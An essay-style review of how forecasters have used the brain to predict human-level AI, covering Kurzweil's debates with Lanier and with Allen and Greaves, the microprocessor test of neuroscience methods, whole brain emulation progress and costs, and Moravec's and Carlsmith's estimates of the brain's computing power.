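In his reply on Edge, Kurzweil compared two speech-recognition programs. One sold for $5,000 in 1985, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not recognize continuous speech. The other sold for $50 when he wrote, had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could recognize continuous speech. That is 10,000 times as many words per dollar. But the comparison does not separate software improvements from hardware improvements, because a program with a larger vocabulary benefits greatly from a faster processor and more memory.

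Kurzweil also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, which he offered as proof that software was improving exponentially too. But he estimated that the computing power a dollar bought doubled every year. At those rates, productivity would grow about 23-fold from 2002 to 2029, and computing power per dollar about 134 million-fold. So Kurzweil's own figures support Lanier's view that programming improves far more slowly than hardware.

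Kurzweil proposed two ways around this. Programmers could learn the methods of intelligence from the brain, and they could use self-organising systems such as neural networks.

The second idea turned out to matter more. Lanier treated hardware and software as separate problems, which is reasonable when people write every rule by hand. With a neural network, programmers write the training procedure and the computer sets billions of weights. A faster computer can train a larger network on more examples, so better hardware leads to better software. Lanier was right that people could not write out the rules of intelligent conversation, but he underestimated what they could achieve by training a network instead.

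Lanier's broader complaint about extrapolation was that a trend may continue and still not bring the results people expect from it. His example, in The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, is a failed forecast by Time magazine that he considers a reasonable extrapolation from legitimate data. Technology kept improving exponentially, but the predicted results did not follow. He suggests several reasons, including public opposition to nuclear power and the lock-in of cars and freeways. Kurzweil argued on Edge that exponential growth applies specifically to information. He thought transport had levelled off partly because better communication had met many of the needs people once travelled for. This reply defends the trend in computing, but doesn't show that the trend will bring the results people expect.

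### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. Its target was Kurzweil's prediction of a Singularity around 2045, not his bet for 2029. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out the argument as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs suitable software as well as hardware.
2. To get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch.
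3. None of these is likely to happen by 2045.
4. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves gave most attention to understanding the brain. In the passages collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they write that science often advances irregularly, with unpredictable insights interrupting slow laboratory work. A new theory may also force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled. AI Impacts lists their examples from neuroscience, which include the discovery of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses.

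Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the complexity brake, by which they meant that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it. In the passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the more closely researchers look at neurons, the more variation they find. They expected the brake to slow progress for the foreseeable future, though not forever, since the brain is finite and obeys physical laws.

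Suppose that research capacity doubles every year, but the brake makes each discovery take twice as much work as the one before. If scientists make one discovery in the first year, they will make only one in each year that follows. Their knowledge will grow linearly even though their tools improve exponentially. So Kurzweil could be right about computers and brain scanners and still be wrong about how soon anyone would understand the brain.

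Allen and Greaves thought duplication would run into a similar problem. A scan can show how a brain's parts fit together, but building a working model also requires knowing how each part behaves. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that they compared this to simulating a bird's flight, which a programmer could not do from the bird's anatomy alone. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand, though they still need to know something about the parts.

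They were no more hopeful about building an equivalent from scratch. According to AI Impacts, they thought AI research was far from that goal, was not improving exponentially and faced a complexity brake of its own.

### Kurzweil's reply to Allen and Greaves

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints parts of both articles and includes his main arguments.

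Allen and Greaves had written that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that all such extrapolations "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared the law to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas particle, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. He argued that the overall trend is likewise predictable, even though individual projects are not. He also repeated his point that engineers replace a technology when it reaches its limits.

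The comparison with a gas works fairly well for the price of computing, because thousands of engineers contribute small improvements and their successes and failures average out. It works less well for theories of the brain, where progress may depend on a few major insights, too few to average out.

Kurzweil also rejected the idea that every neural circuit is unique. He again argued that because the genome is small, the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. He said that experience adds information, but that it can do so for an AI system too.

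Later research gives each side some support. Science News' *What a look at more than 3,000 kinds of cells* describes 21 papers that found great diversity among brain cells and differences between one person's brain and another's. Allen and Greaves expected this sort of result from a closer look. But the brain has 86 billion neurons, so even if every kind of cell were a kind of neuron, the average kind would have nearly 30 million members. The brain therefore also contains a great deal of repetition.

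But repetition does not make a system easy to understand. A speaker quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* said that data about the brain grow exponentially while understanding grows more slowly than linearly. As an example, the speaker cited basic questions about cortical circuits that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel raised in 1962 and that were still unanswered 50 years later.

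Finally, Kurzweil said he wanted researchers to extract methods from the brain that could speed up AI, not to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He added that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". This is a good answer to the claim that AI software requires a theory of human thought, but it also weakens his earlier argument that the brain was the critical source of that software.

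AI Impacts concluded that Allen and Greaves had not given enough evidence to show that progress would be too slow. To judge that, one would need to measure how much progress brain science and AI had made, how fast they were advancing and how much work remained. PZ Myers had made much the same criticism of Kurzweil.

### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

If neuroscientists lack only data, better scanners and recording devices should soon solve the problem. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, expected advances in molecular biology to make brain data much easier to collect. Interpreting the data might then replace collecting it as the bottleneck.

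Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether neuroscience's methods could interpret such data. They applied the methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers, which engineers understand completely. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the circuits and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). A simulator built from these connections calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

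Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and recorded ten simulated seconds of each. They knew that a good explanation would describe how the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. If the methods worked, they would help reveal this cycle and the circuits responsible for it.

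Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording likewise disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and one game happened to need them at a point when the others did not. A naive researcher might instead conclude that the chip had transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

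They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as researchers look for neurons that respond to particular sights. They found some strong relationships, but none of the five transistors they displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms that looked quite like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation and gave little idea of how information moved through the chip.

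Other methods did better. One statistical technique tests whether past activity in one area helps to predict activity in another. It detected the decoder's influence on the chip's status bits, but in Pitfall it missed an influence of the accumulator, where the chip stores results, on other storage circuits. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. None of the methods came close to explaining how the chip carries out an instruction.

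Jonas and Kording argue that a microprocessor should in many respects be easier to understand than a brain. It has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts, and they could record from or damage any part they liked. They agree that brains are different, having evolved rather than been engineered, and that they are slower and noisier and do far more at once. But they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

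More seriously, Jonas and Kording tested the methods under poor conditions. Their simulator ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, so they watched the chip start up and could not vary its inputs. Neuroscientists who study vision can choose what an animal sees, which is how they learned that some neurons respond to edges at particular angles. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that simpler tasks would have made the damage experiments more informative, and that researchers who already suspected the chip contained adding circuits could have searched for them. So the experiment does not prove that neuroscience cannot explain the brain, but it does show that researchers can have a complete wiring diagram and perfect recordings, apply several standard methods and still miss how a fairly simple machine works.

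The wiring diagram, together with knowledge of how a transistor behaves, was enough to build a simulation that runs the games. Building such a simulation requires knowing what each part does, but not that a certain group of parts adds numbers.

### Whether AI has to wait for neuroscience

Allen and Greaves were probably right that the brain is very hard to understand. The microprocessor experiment supports this, and no one can yet explain how a human brain produces a sentence. But they also claimed that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software". Language models are strong evidence against that claim, because they can solve research-level problems in mathematics even though their developers have no detailed theory of how a mathematician thinks.

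Developers still do not fully understand the networks they have trained. Jonas and Kording made this point in 2017, when researchers had made some progress in explaining networks that classify images but found more complex ones opaque. They suggested that the brain may be equally hard to understand if it learns in a similar way. Their observation also implies that people can build a capable system before they understand it, whereas Allen and Greaves thought that understanding had to come first.

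*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* makes the point with an imaginary sceptic about flying machines, who objects that birds flap their wings while the machines have propellers, and that a bird's anatomy may matter in far more detail than the designers have allowed for. Aeroplanes fly despite these differences. The comparison is imperfect because aeroplane designers had some understanding of lift, even if they knew little about feathers. Allen and Greaves could reply that AI needs an equivalent theory of intelligence. But the developers of language models made a lot of progress with a training procedure, a great deal of text and much less theory than an aeroplane designer has.

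Trained networks may still stall before they can do everything people can, and the rest may require a better understanding of the brain. Their poor performance on simple pictures shows that some of the work remains. But Allen and Greaves gave no reason to expect progress to stop at a point where machines had mastered advanced mathematics but not counting. Their forecast for 2045 depended on AI research being slow, and they did not foresee that it would get so far by 2026.

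## Copying a brain without understanding it

Jonas and Kording's simulated chip ran video games even though none of their methods explained how. Whole brain emulation would similarly run a copy of a brain without explaining how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) set out a plan for doing this, following a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Emulation needs no theory of thought, so it would avoid much of Allen and Greaves's complexity brake.

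### Knowing the parts

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people can know the layout of a piece of cortex, and how it responds to signals, without knowing what the layout is for. An emulation needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and rules for calculating each moment's state from the one before:

next state = *f*(current state, inputs)

For a single neuron, *f* might give the change in voltage when a signal arrives.

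Researchers would still need to know enough about the brain to choose which details to record, and enough about how whole brains behave to tell whether, for example, the copy's sleep resembled real sleep.

The plan also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation: below some level of detail, a simple summary of what the parts do can replace simulating them. A programmer can emulate a computer's logic without tracking the currents in its circuits. Turbulent water has no such level, so nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. If brains also lack such a level, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible.

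They do not expect a copy to do exactly what the original would have done. Small errors can grow, but brains are noisy, so even the same brain would not behave identically twice. They suggest that a model is good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

### From a dead brain to a running model

Researchers would first preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into thin slices and image each one. The workshop's consensus was that each pixel should cover 5 by 5 nanometres and each slice should be 50 nanometres thick, because the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres across. Software would then align the images and trace every neuron from slice to slice. Tracing programs sometimes break one neuron into pieces or join two together, so people have to proofread the results.

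Researchers would then have to infer from the scan what each neuron and synapse does, and there is some evidence that they can. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers measured synapses electrically in slices of mouse cortex and then examined them under an electron microscope. The size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. But other properties depend on molecules that electron microscopes mostly don't show. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and dyes can then mark particular proteins.

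To run the model, a computer applies an equation to every neuron many times per simulated second. One of the simplest treats a neuron as a leaky container of charge:

rate of change of voltage = (resting voltage − voltage + resistance × incoming current) ÷ time constant

When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Simulating this takes 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond. A model that follows the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane takes hundreds of FLOP, or more than a thousand, but reproduces the shape of real pulses.

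Finally, the copy needs a body, real or simulated, to supply sensations and carry out movements. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the human body in detail would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, far less than simulating the brain. They did not consider the body a major bottleneck, although a new emulation might have to learn to use an unfamiliar body.

They also proposed a good test for the whole procedure. Researchers could train an animal such as a snail, scan its brain and check whether the emulation remembers the training, which a model that merely behaves like a typical snail would not.

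### Computing power at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to run a human brain in real time at several levels of detail, and when $1 million would buy enough for each. They used a fast trend based on supercomputers, where performance per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 years, and a slow one based on ordinary computers, where the same growth took 6.4 years.

| What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Fast trend | Slow trend |
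|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Each neuron's pulses and each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| The above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

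Most people at the workshop expected emulation to need a level of detail that takes between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP per second, a ten-million-fold range. Two thought a more abstract model would be enough, and two thought early emulations might need even finer detail. The 10¹⁸ figure appears to contain an arithmetic error. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections, each updated 1,000 times a second at 10 FLOP per update, which gives 10¹⁹.

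For a budget of $1 billion, they subtract about 11 years from the fast trend's dates and 19 from the slow trend's, so a machine at that price should have reached 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in 2008 on the fast trend or 2023 on the slow one. The supercomputer El Capitan ran at more than 1.5 × 10¹⁸ in 2024, and supercomputers of that kind typically cost about $600 million. The slow trend, which was therefore much closer, puts a billion-dollar machine capable of 10²² in about 2049. AI companies may reach 10²² sooner if emulations can use less precise arithmetic, since xAI's cluster of 100,000 chips could already in theory exceed 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second.

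A team at Fudan University in China has simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team had no human connectome, so it estimated the wiring from brain scans in which each point was a cube three millimetres wide, containing a great many neurons. After tuning, the model's activity across the cortex had a correlation of 0.75 with a person's brain scans. Agreement at that scale is almost no evidence that the individual neurons are simulated correctly.

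### What researchers have mapped and recorded

The table shows how far research had got by autumn 2025, according to a report by Zanichelli and colleagues and to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Maximilian Schons, a physician, led the work on the report and wrote the guide.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten animals mapped | 50% |
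| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | A female brain and a male central nervous system mapped | 1% |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre imaged, about 2% of its neurons proofread | 1–2% |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre imaged, 104 neurons proofread | Almost none |

Emulating a brain requires recordings of its activity as well as a map of its wiring. A connectome might show that one neuron contacts another at twelve synapses, but not how easily the second neuron fires or how quickly it recovers. Modellers can adjust the values for these properties until the simulated activity matches a recording, but several different settings may produce the same activity. To choose between them, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see how the others respond.

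Recording is also harder to scale up than mapping, which uses a preserved brain that can stay under the microscope for as long as the work takes. The usual recording method makes active neurons glow, but it often takes only 1 to 30 images a second, too slow to catch every pulse. Light scatters in brain tissue, so in a mouse the method reveals individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Schons thinks researchers may not record a whole mouse brain until late this century, if they ever do.

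For a mouse or a person, the plan depends on predicting what neurons do from their structure and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved challenge and propose learning to do it in small animals first. One project has recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva for about two hours and then scanned the same brain. Once the fish's connectome is complete, researchers can build a model from the scan and check how well it predicts the recording.

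### The price of a connectome

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. Much of the saving comes from better tracing software. In a fly brain imaged in 2018, reconstructing one neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. A later project cut proofreading to 19 minutes a neuron.

Mouse neurons are larger and have more complicated branches. Proofreading the nearby branches of one pyramidal neuron in the cortex takes about 40 hours. At that rate, 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million working years. The actual total would be lower, because pyramidal neurons are among the hardest to trace, but the work still has to be automated. Google's PATHFINDER software reportedly makes proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, labels neurons with different combinations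 of proteins so that software can match separated pieces of the same cell.

At $100 per neuron, a fly connectome would cost $14 million, a mouse connectome $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. At $1 per neuron, they would cost $140,000, $70 million and $86 billion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects that once software does nearly all the proofreading, the first mouse connectome will cost a few hundred million dollars and the first human one about $100 billion.

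To map a human brain for $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. The price for small animals fell 165-fold in nearly forty years, and it would have to fall another 10,000-fold. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, while all the world's digital storage holds about 16 zettabytes.

At a dollar per neuron, fly connectomes would be routine and a large research programme could afford a mouse connectome, but a human one would still need a national effort. All these prices cover only the wiring, not recordings of activity.

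### The worm

Critics of emulation often point out that researchers have had the worm's connectome since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. The original map took 15 years and combined parts of five animals. It includes about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which connect cells electrically.

The volunteer project OpenWorm, launched in 2011, built a simulated worm body and a nervous system to drive it. The model can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals from the body do not return to the neurons. Few of the worm's ion channels had been measured directly, so the modellers estimated many values from other species.

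BAAIWorm, published in 2024, closed this loop. It simulates 136 of the 300 neurons in detail, together with 96 muscles and the surrounding fluid, and the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it. Its neurons' activity also resembles recordings from real worms, but this is weak evidence because the modellers chose the synapse strengths to produce that resemblance. Unlike real worms, the model doesn't learn, sleep, search for food or avoid uncomfortable temperatures.

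The worm's wiring diagram, or connectome, leaves out much of how its neurons communicate. Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those predicted from the connectome, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act away from synapses. The worm has more than 300 of these signalling molecules, called neuropeptides. As many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections also differ between individual worms.

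Recordings are hard to get because the worm bends and swings its head as it crawls, and software loses track of which neuron is which. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on combined recordings from 284 worms to predict the next moments of activity. The predictions were good for about 20 time steps. The researchers estimated that they would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to reach 180 steps.

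Schons replies to the critics that modellers never had the data they needed. He is right that the method has not had a fair test on the worm. But the same facts count against his hopes for larger brains. If researchers cannot yet work out from the worm's wiring how signals travel through its 300 neurons, they have little reason to be confident about the human brain's 86 billion. They plan to add detailed molecular maps, which may help, but nobody has shown that these will be enough.

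### The fruit fly

The fly gives much better evidence for copying. Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 127,000 neurons of the adult fly's brain, joined by over 50 million synapses, using the simple leaky equation for each neuron. They set the strength of every connection with one rule:

effect of neuron A on neuron B = *W* × number of synapses from A to B × (+1 if A excites, −1 if A inhibits)

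The constant *W* is the same throughout the brain, and it was the only number that had to be fitted. It was chosen so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

The researchers then activated or silenced other neurons in the model, and compared the results with recordings and with real flies in which they had done the same. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. The model also suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

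The model had only one fitted number, which left little room to force agreement, so this is strong evidence that a connectome can reveal how a signal gets from a sense organ to a muscle. Shiu co-wrote the 2025 report, but the result rests on experiments with real flies, not on that report's judgement. However, the tests covered only feeding and grooming, two circuits that biologists already knew well. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also has no gap junctions, no learning and no body.

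Other teams have simulated the fly's body. The 2024 version of NeuroMechFly can see, smell, follow a scent and avoid obstacles, and in one task it used a model of the fly's visual system based on its real wiring. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) made a simulated fly that walks and makes rapid turns in flight. Its controller is an artificial neural network trained to imitate recordings of real flies.

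A simulated fly can move convincingly without a copy of a fly's brain. Judging an embodied emulation therefore requires distinguishing movements that come from the connectome from those that come from a trained controller or the mechanics of the body. A useful check would be to scramble the connectome's wiring and see whether the behaviour breaks down.

### Blue Brain and the mouse

The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, aimed to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project took on related goals in 2013, with roughly €1 billion in funding over ten years.

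Blue Brain started before anyone had large connectomes of mammals, so its researchers had to generate the wiring. They filled a simulated piece of rat cortex with neurons of 60 shapes, at the densities experimenters had measured. Wherever the branches of two neurons came close enough, the software placed a possible connection. It then removed connections until the number of synapses matched the number in real tissue.

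The most important recent version, published in 2024, contains 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the number in a rat's brain, and 14.2 billion synapses. Its spontaneous activity and its response to simulated whisker movements resemble those of living cortex. When the researchers silenced selected neurons, the model reproduced the results of similar experiments in animals.

The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such wiring is realistic only in a statistical sense. The method can get the average number of connections right and still miss the particular circuits that brain function depends on. The whisker test is also weak because whiskers mainly stimulate a different part of the cortex from the one the model represents.

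Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, and says that several of its original goals proved harder than expected. This understates the shortfall, since the project set out to simulate a rodent brain and modelled a fiftieth of one. Its record is a good reason to distrust early promises about mammals. It is weaker evidence against copying as a method, because Blue Brain had no complete wiring to copy.

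The Allen Institute in Seattle attempted something smaller. Billeh and colleagues (2020) modelled about 52,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex in detail, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and compared the model's responses to moving stripes with recordings from mice. Independent experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about the wiring. A later team found that electrical currents in the model did not match those in real mice, and improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain areas. The model is still far from a mouse brain, but researchers could find out where it was wrong and correct it.

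### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons thinks researchers could produce an accurate emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish brain in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that the cost could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. His range for a human emulation runs from the late 2040s to almost 2100.

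The early end of that range looks optimistic. Schons's human budget is below his own estimate of $100 billion for the first human connectome, so he assumes that mapping will become much cheaper. He also assumes that researchers will learn to predict a neuron's activity from its structure, which he calls speculative.

In 2008 there was a reasonable case that emulation might come before other forms of human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that emulation researchers could measure how far they had to go, while AI researchers had no clear way to do so. Better microscopes and faster computers would bring emulation steadily closer, but AI might depend on an idea that nobody had yet had. Sandberg and Bostrom also recognised that AI could arrive first.

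Human-level AI will now very probably arrive before brain emulation. Language models already do research-level mathematics, while the best emulations reproduce a few behaviours of a fly. Emulation could still come first if AI stalled for decades short of human level, or if governments stopped AI development and paid for brain scanning instead. Advanced AI might also speed up emulation, but AI would then have arrived first. Schons doubts that even this would help much, because tissue takes time to prepare and image, and many steps must be done in sequence.

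Partial success would tend to favour AI as well. Sandberg and Bostrom expected engineers to apply what they learned from incomplete emulations to pattern recognition and AI. If somebody found a valuable learning method in a mouse's brain, a company could use it in an artificial network long before anyone had scanned a human brain to emulate it.

The first human emulation might also be less useful than it sounds. Schons expects it to combine data from many people, so it would not have any one person's memories. If knowledge depends on the exact pattern of synaptic strengths, a composite brain might know very little and have to learn as a child does, which it could do only if the modellers had also got the rules of learning right. Schons estimates that running it would take about 20,000 graphics processors.

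### What a working copy would teach

Kurzweil wanted methods from the brain that programmers could use elsewhere, but an emulation might not provide any. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that researchers could know all of a brain's parts and interactions and still not see how they produce intelligence, in which case they would understand the emulation no better than the original brain.

The usual reply is that a copy is much easier to study, because experimenters could record every neuron, repeat the same moment with one synapse changed, and undo any damage. Schons quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," which does not imply that people understand whatever they can create. Jonas and Kording had nearly all these experimental advantages with their simulated chip, and their analysis still failed to explain how it worked.

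Research on the fly's visual system is more encouraging. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 simulated neurons with the fly's wiring and trained it to detect movement in film clips. Its neurons developed many of the responses that biologists had found in real flies, including stronger responses to movement in particular directions. When the researchers altered the wiring, or swapped excitation and inhibition, the results were much worse. They could learn which features of the circuit mattered because they already knew that its function was to detect movement. Nobody can yet describe the function of most circuits in the human cortex so precisely.

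Someone who only wants a human-level machine could build one without understanding how the brain works, because a working emulation of an educated adult's brain would already be one. Its owner could copy it or run it faster on better hardware. To improve its judgement or memory, however, programmers would have to know which of its trillions of synapses to change.

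## Using the brain to estimate the computing power needed

Some forecasters use the brain only to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs. They reason that the brain proves human-level thought is possible with a certain amount of computing power, so human-level AI should become feasible at about the time people can afford that much. They assume that a lack of hardware is holding AI back, and that programmers will find the software fairly soon once they have the machines.

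The roboticist Hans Moravec came to this view in the early 1970s, when his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for simple stereo vision. As Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, most AI researchers disagreed. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that these would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

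### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec looked for a part of the nervous system whose job programs could already do. He chose the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image. It sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the view, about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, so matching the retina takes:

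1 million patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started from the same billion but scaled it by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. In *The Universal Robot*, he equated this to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

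To get dates, Moravec extended the trend in computer prices. In 1988 he projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. By 1998 his target was ten times higher, but he still expected a $1,000 machine to reach it in the 2020s because prices had fallen faster than he expected. He focused on the $1,000 machine because he thought nobody would use a supercomputer to do what an ordinary person can do. He expected human-level AI to take longer. *Rise of the Robots* predicts that computers of this speed will start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

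The advantage of Moravec's method is that he doesn't have to decide which biological details matter, because he compares what the retina does with what a program does. But the comparison depends on his description of the retina, which leaves out that the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to different lighting. A program that did all of this would need more instructions. Extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain is even less reliable, since it assumes that every cubic millimetre of tissue does the same amount of computing.

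Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the estimated power, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because Moravec had no independent way to measure that fraction and might have found a tenth or a hundredth just as plausible.

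Moravec had better evidence that hardware sets the pace of AI. Robots could track a white line with a million instructions per second and follow a road with a hundred million. In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the field should therefore give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. AI companies have since concentrated enormous computing power in a few laboratories, and the results suggest that the largest machines matter more than those the typical researcher uses.

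### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, and consulted more than 30 experts. In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

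| Method | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Model the brain's signals and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from the retina, using Moravec's figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scale up from the retina, using neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scale up from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit on the brain's energy budget | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Compare communication inside brains and computers | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

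Carlsmith puts most weight on modelling the signals. He takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second:

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

If deciding when a neuron should fire takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second, the total for 10¹¹ neurons is the same range. He thinks the computation needed for learning probably fits within that range too. Other processes, such as slow chemical signals, may be important to thought, but he doubts they would add much computation.

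The range starts well below the 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ that most participants in the Oxford workshop on emulation expected to need. They were estimating what it would take to copy a particular brain, while Carlsmith estimates only what a machine would need to perform as well as a brain.

Carlsmith scales up to the whole brain from EfficientNet-B2, a program that classifies images. It uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ per second at ten images a second, which is about as fast as people recognise them. His middle estimate assumes that a fully human-level classifier would need 100 times more, and that classifying images takes up 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. He calls both assumptions "very made-up". They give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Neural networks that imitate the retina's output give much higher figures than Moravec's edge detectors, but they may do far more arithmetic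 than the task requires.

The energy limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. The brain does not perform FLOP, so an equivalent computer could in principle need more than this. Carlsmith still treats the figure as a ceiling for practical purposes, partly because several experts were confident that the brain operates far below it.

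For communication, he reports other people's estimates, which he hasn't checked. One compares the brain to a single V100, a graphics chip that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. AI Impacts treats signals crossing synapses like messages in a supercomputer's network and estimates 10¹⁶ FLOP per second or more.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the probability that the task needs more than 10²¹ below 10%. He warns that the experts he talked to may have leaned towards low estimates. The methods give overlapping estimates, but several depend on similar guesses about which details of the brain a computer can ignore, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. His estimate is best read as a plausible central value that could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more in either direction.

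### Why training matters more than running

Modern AI needs computing power mainly for training, which even a perfect figure for the brain's speed would leave out. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. A computer that matched the brain's speed and learned as efficiently as a child would still need 32 years to do as much computing as a brain does by the age of 32.

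Since training turns computation into software, its cost is also a measure, though an incomplete one, of how hard the software is to get.

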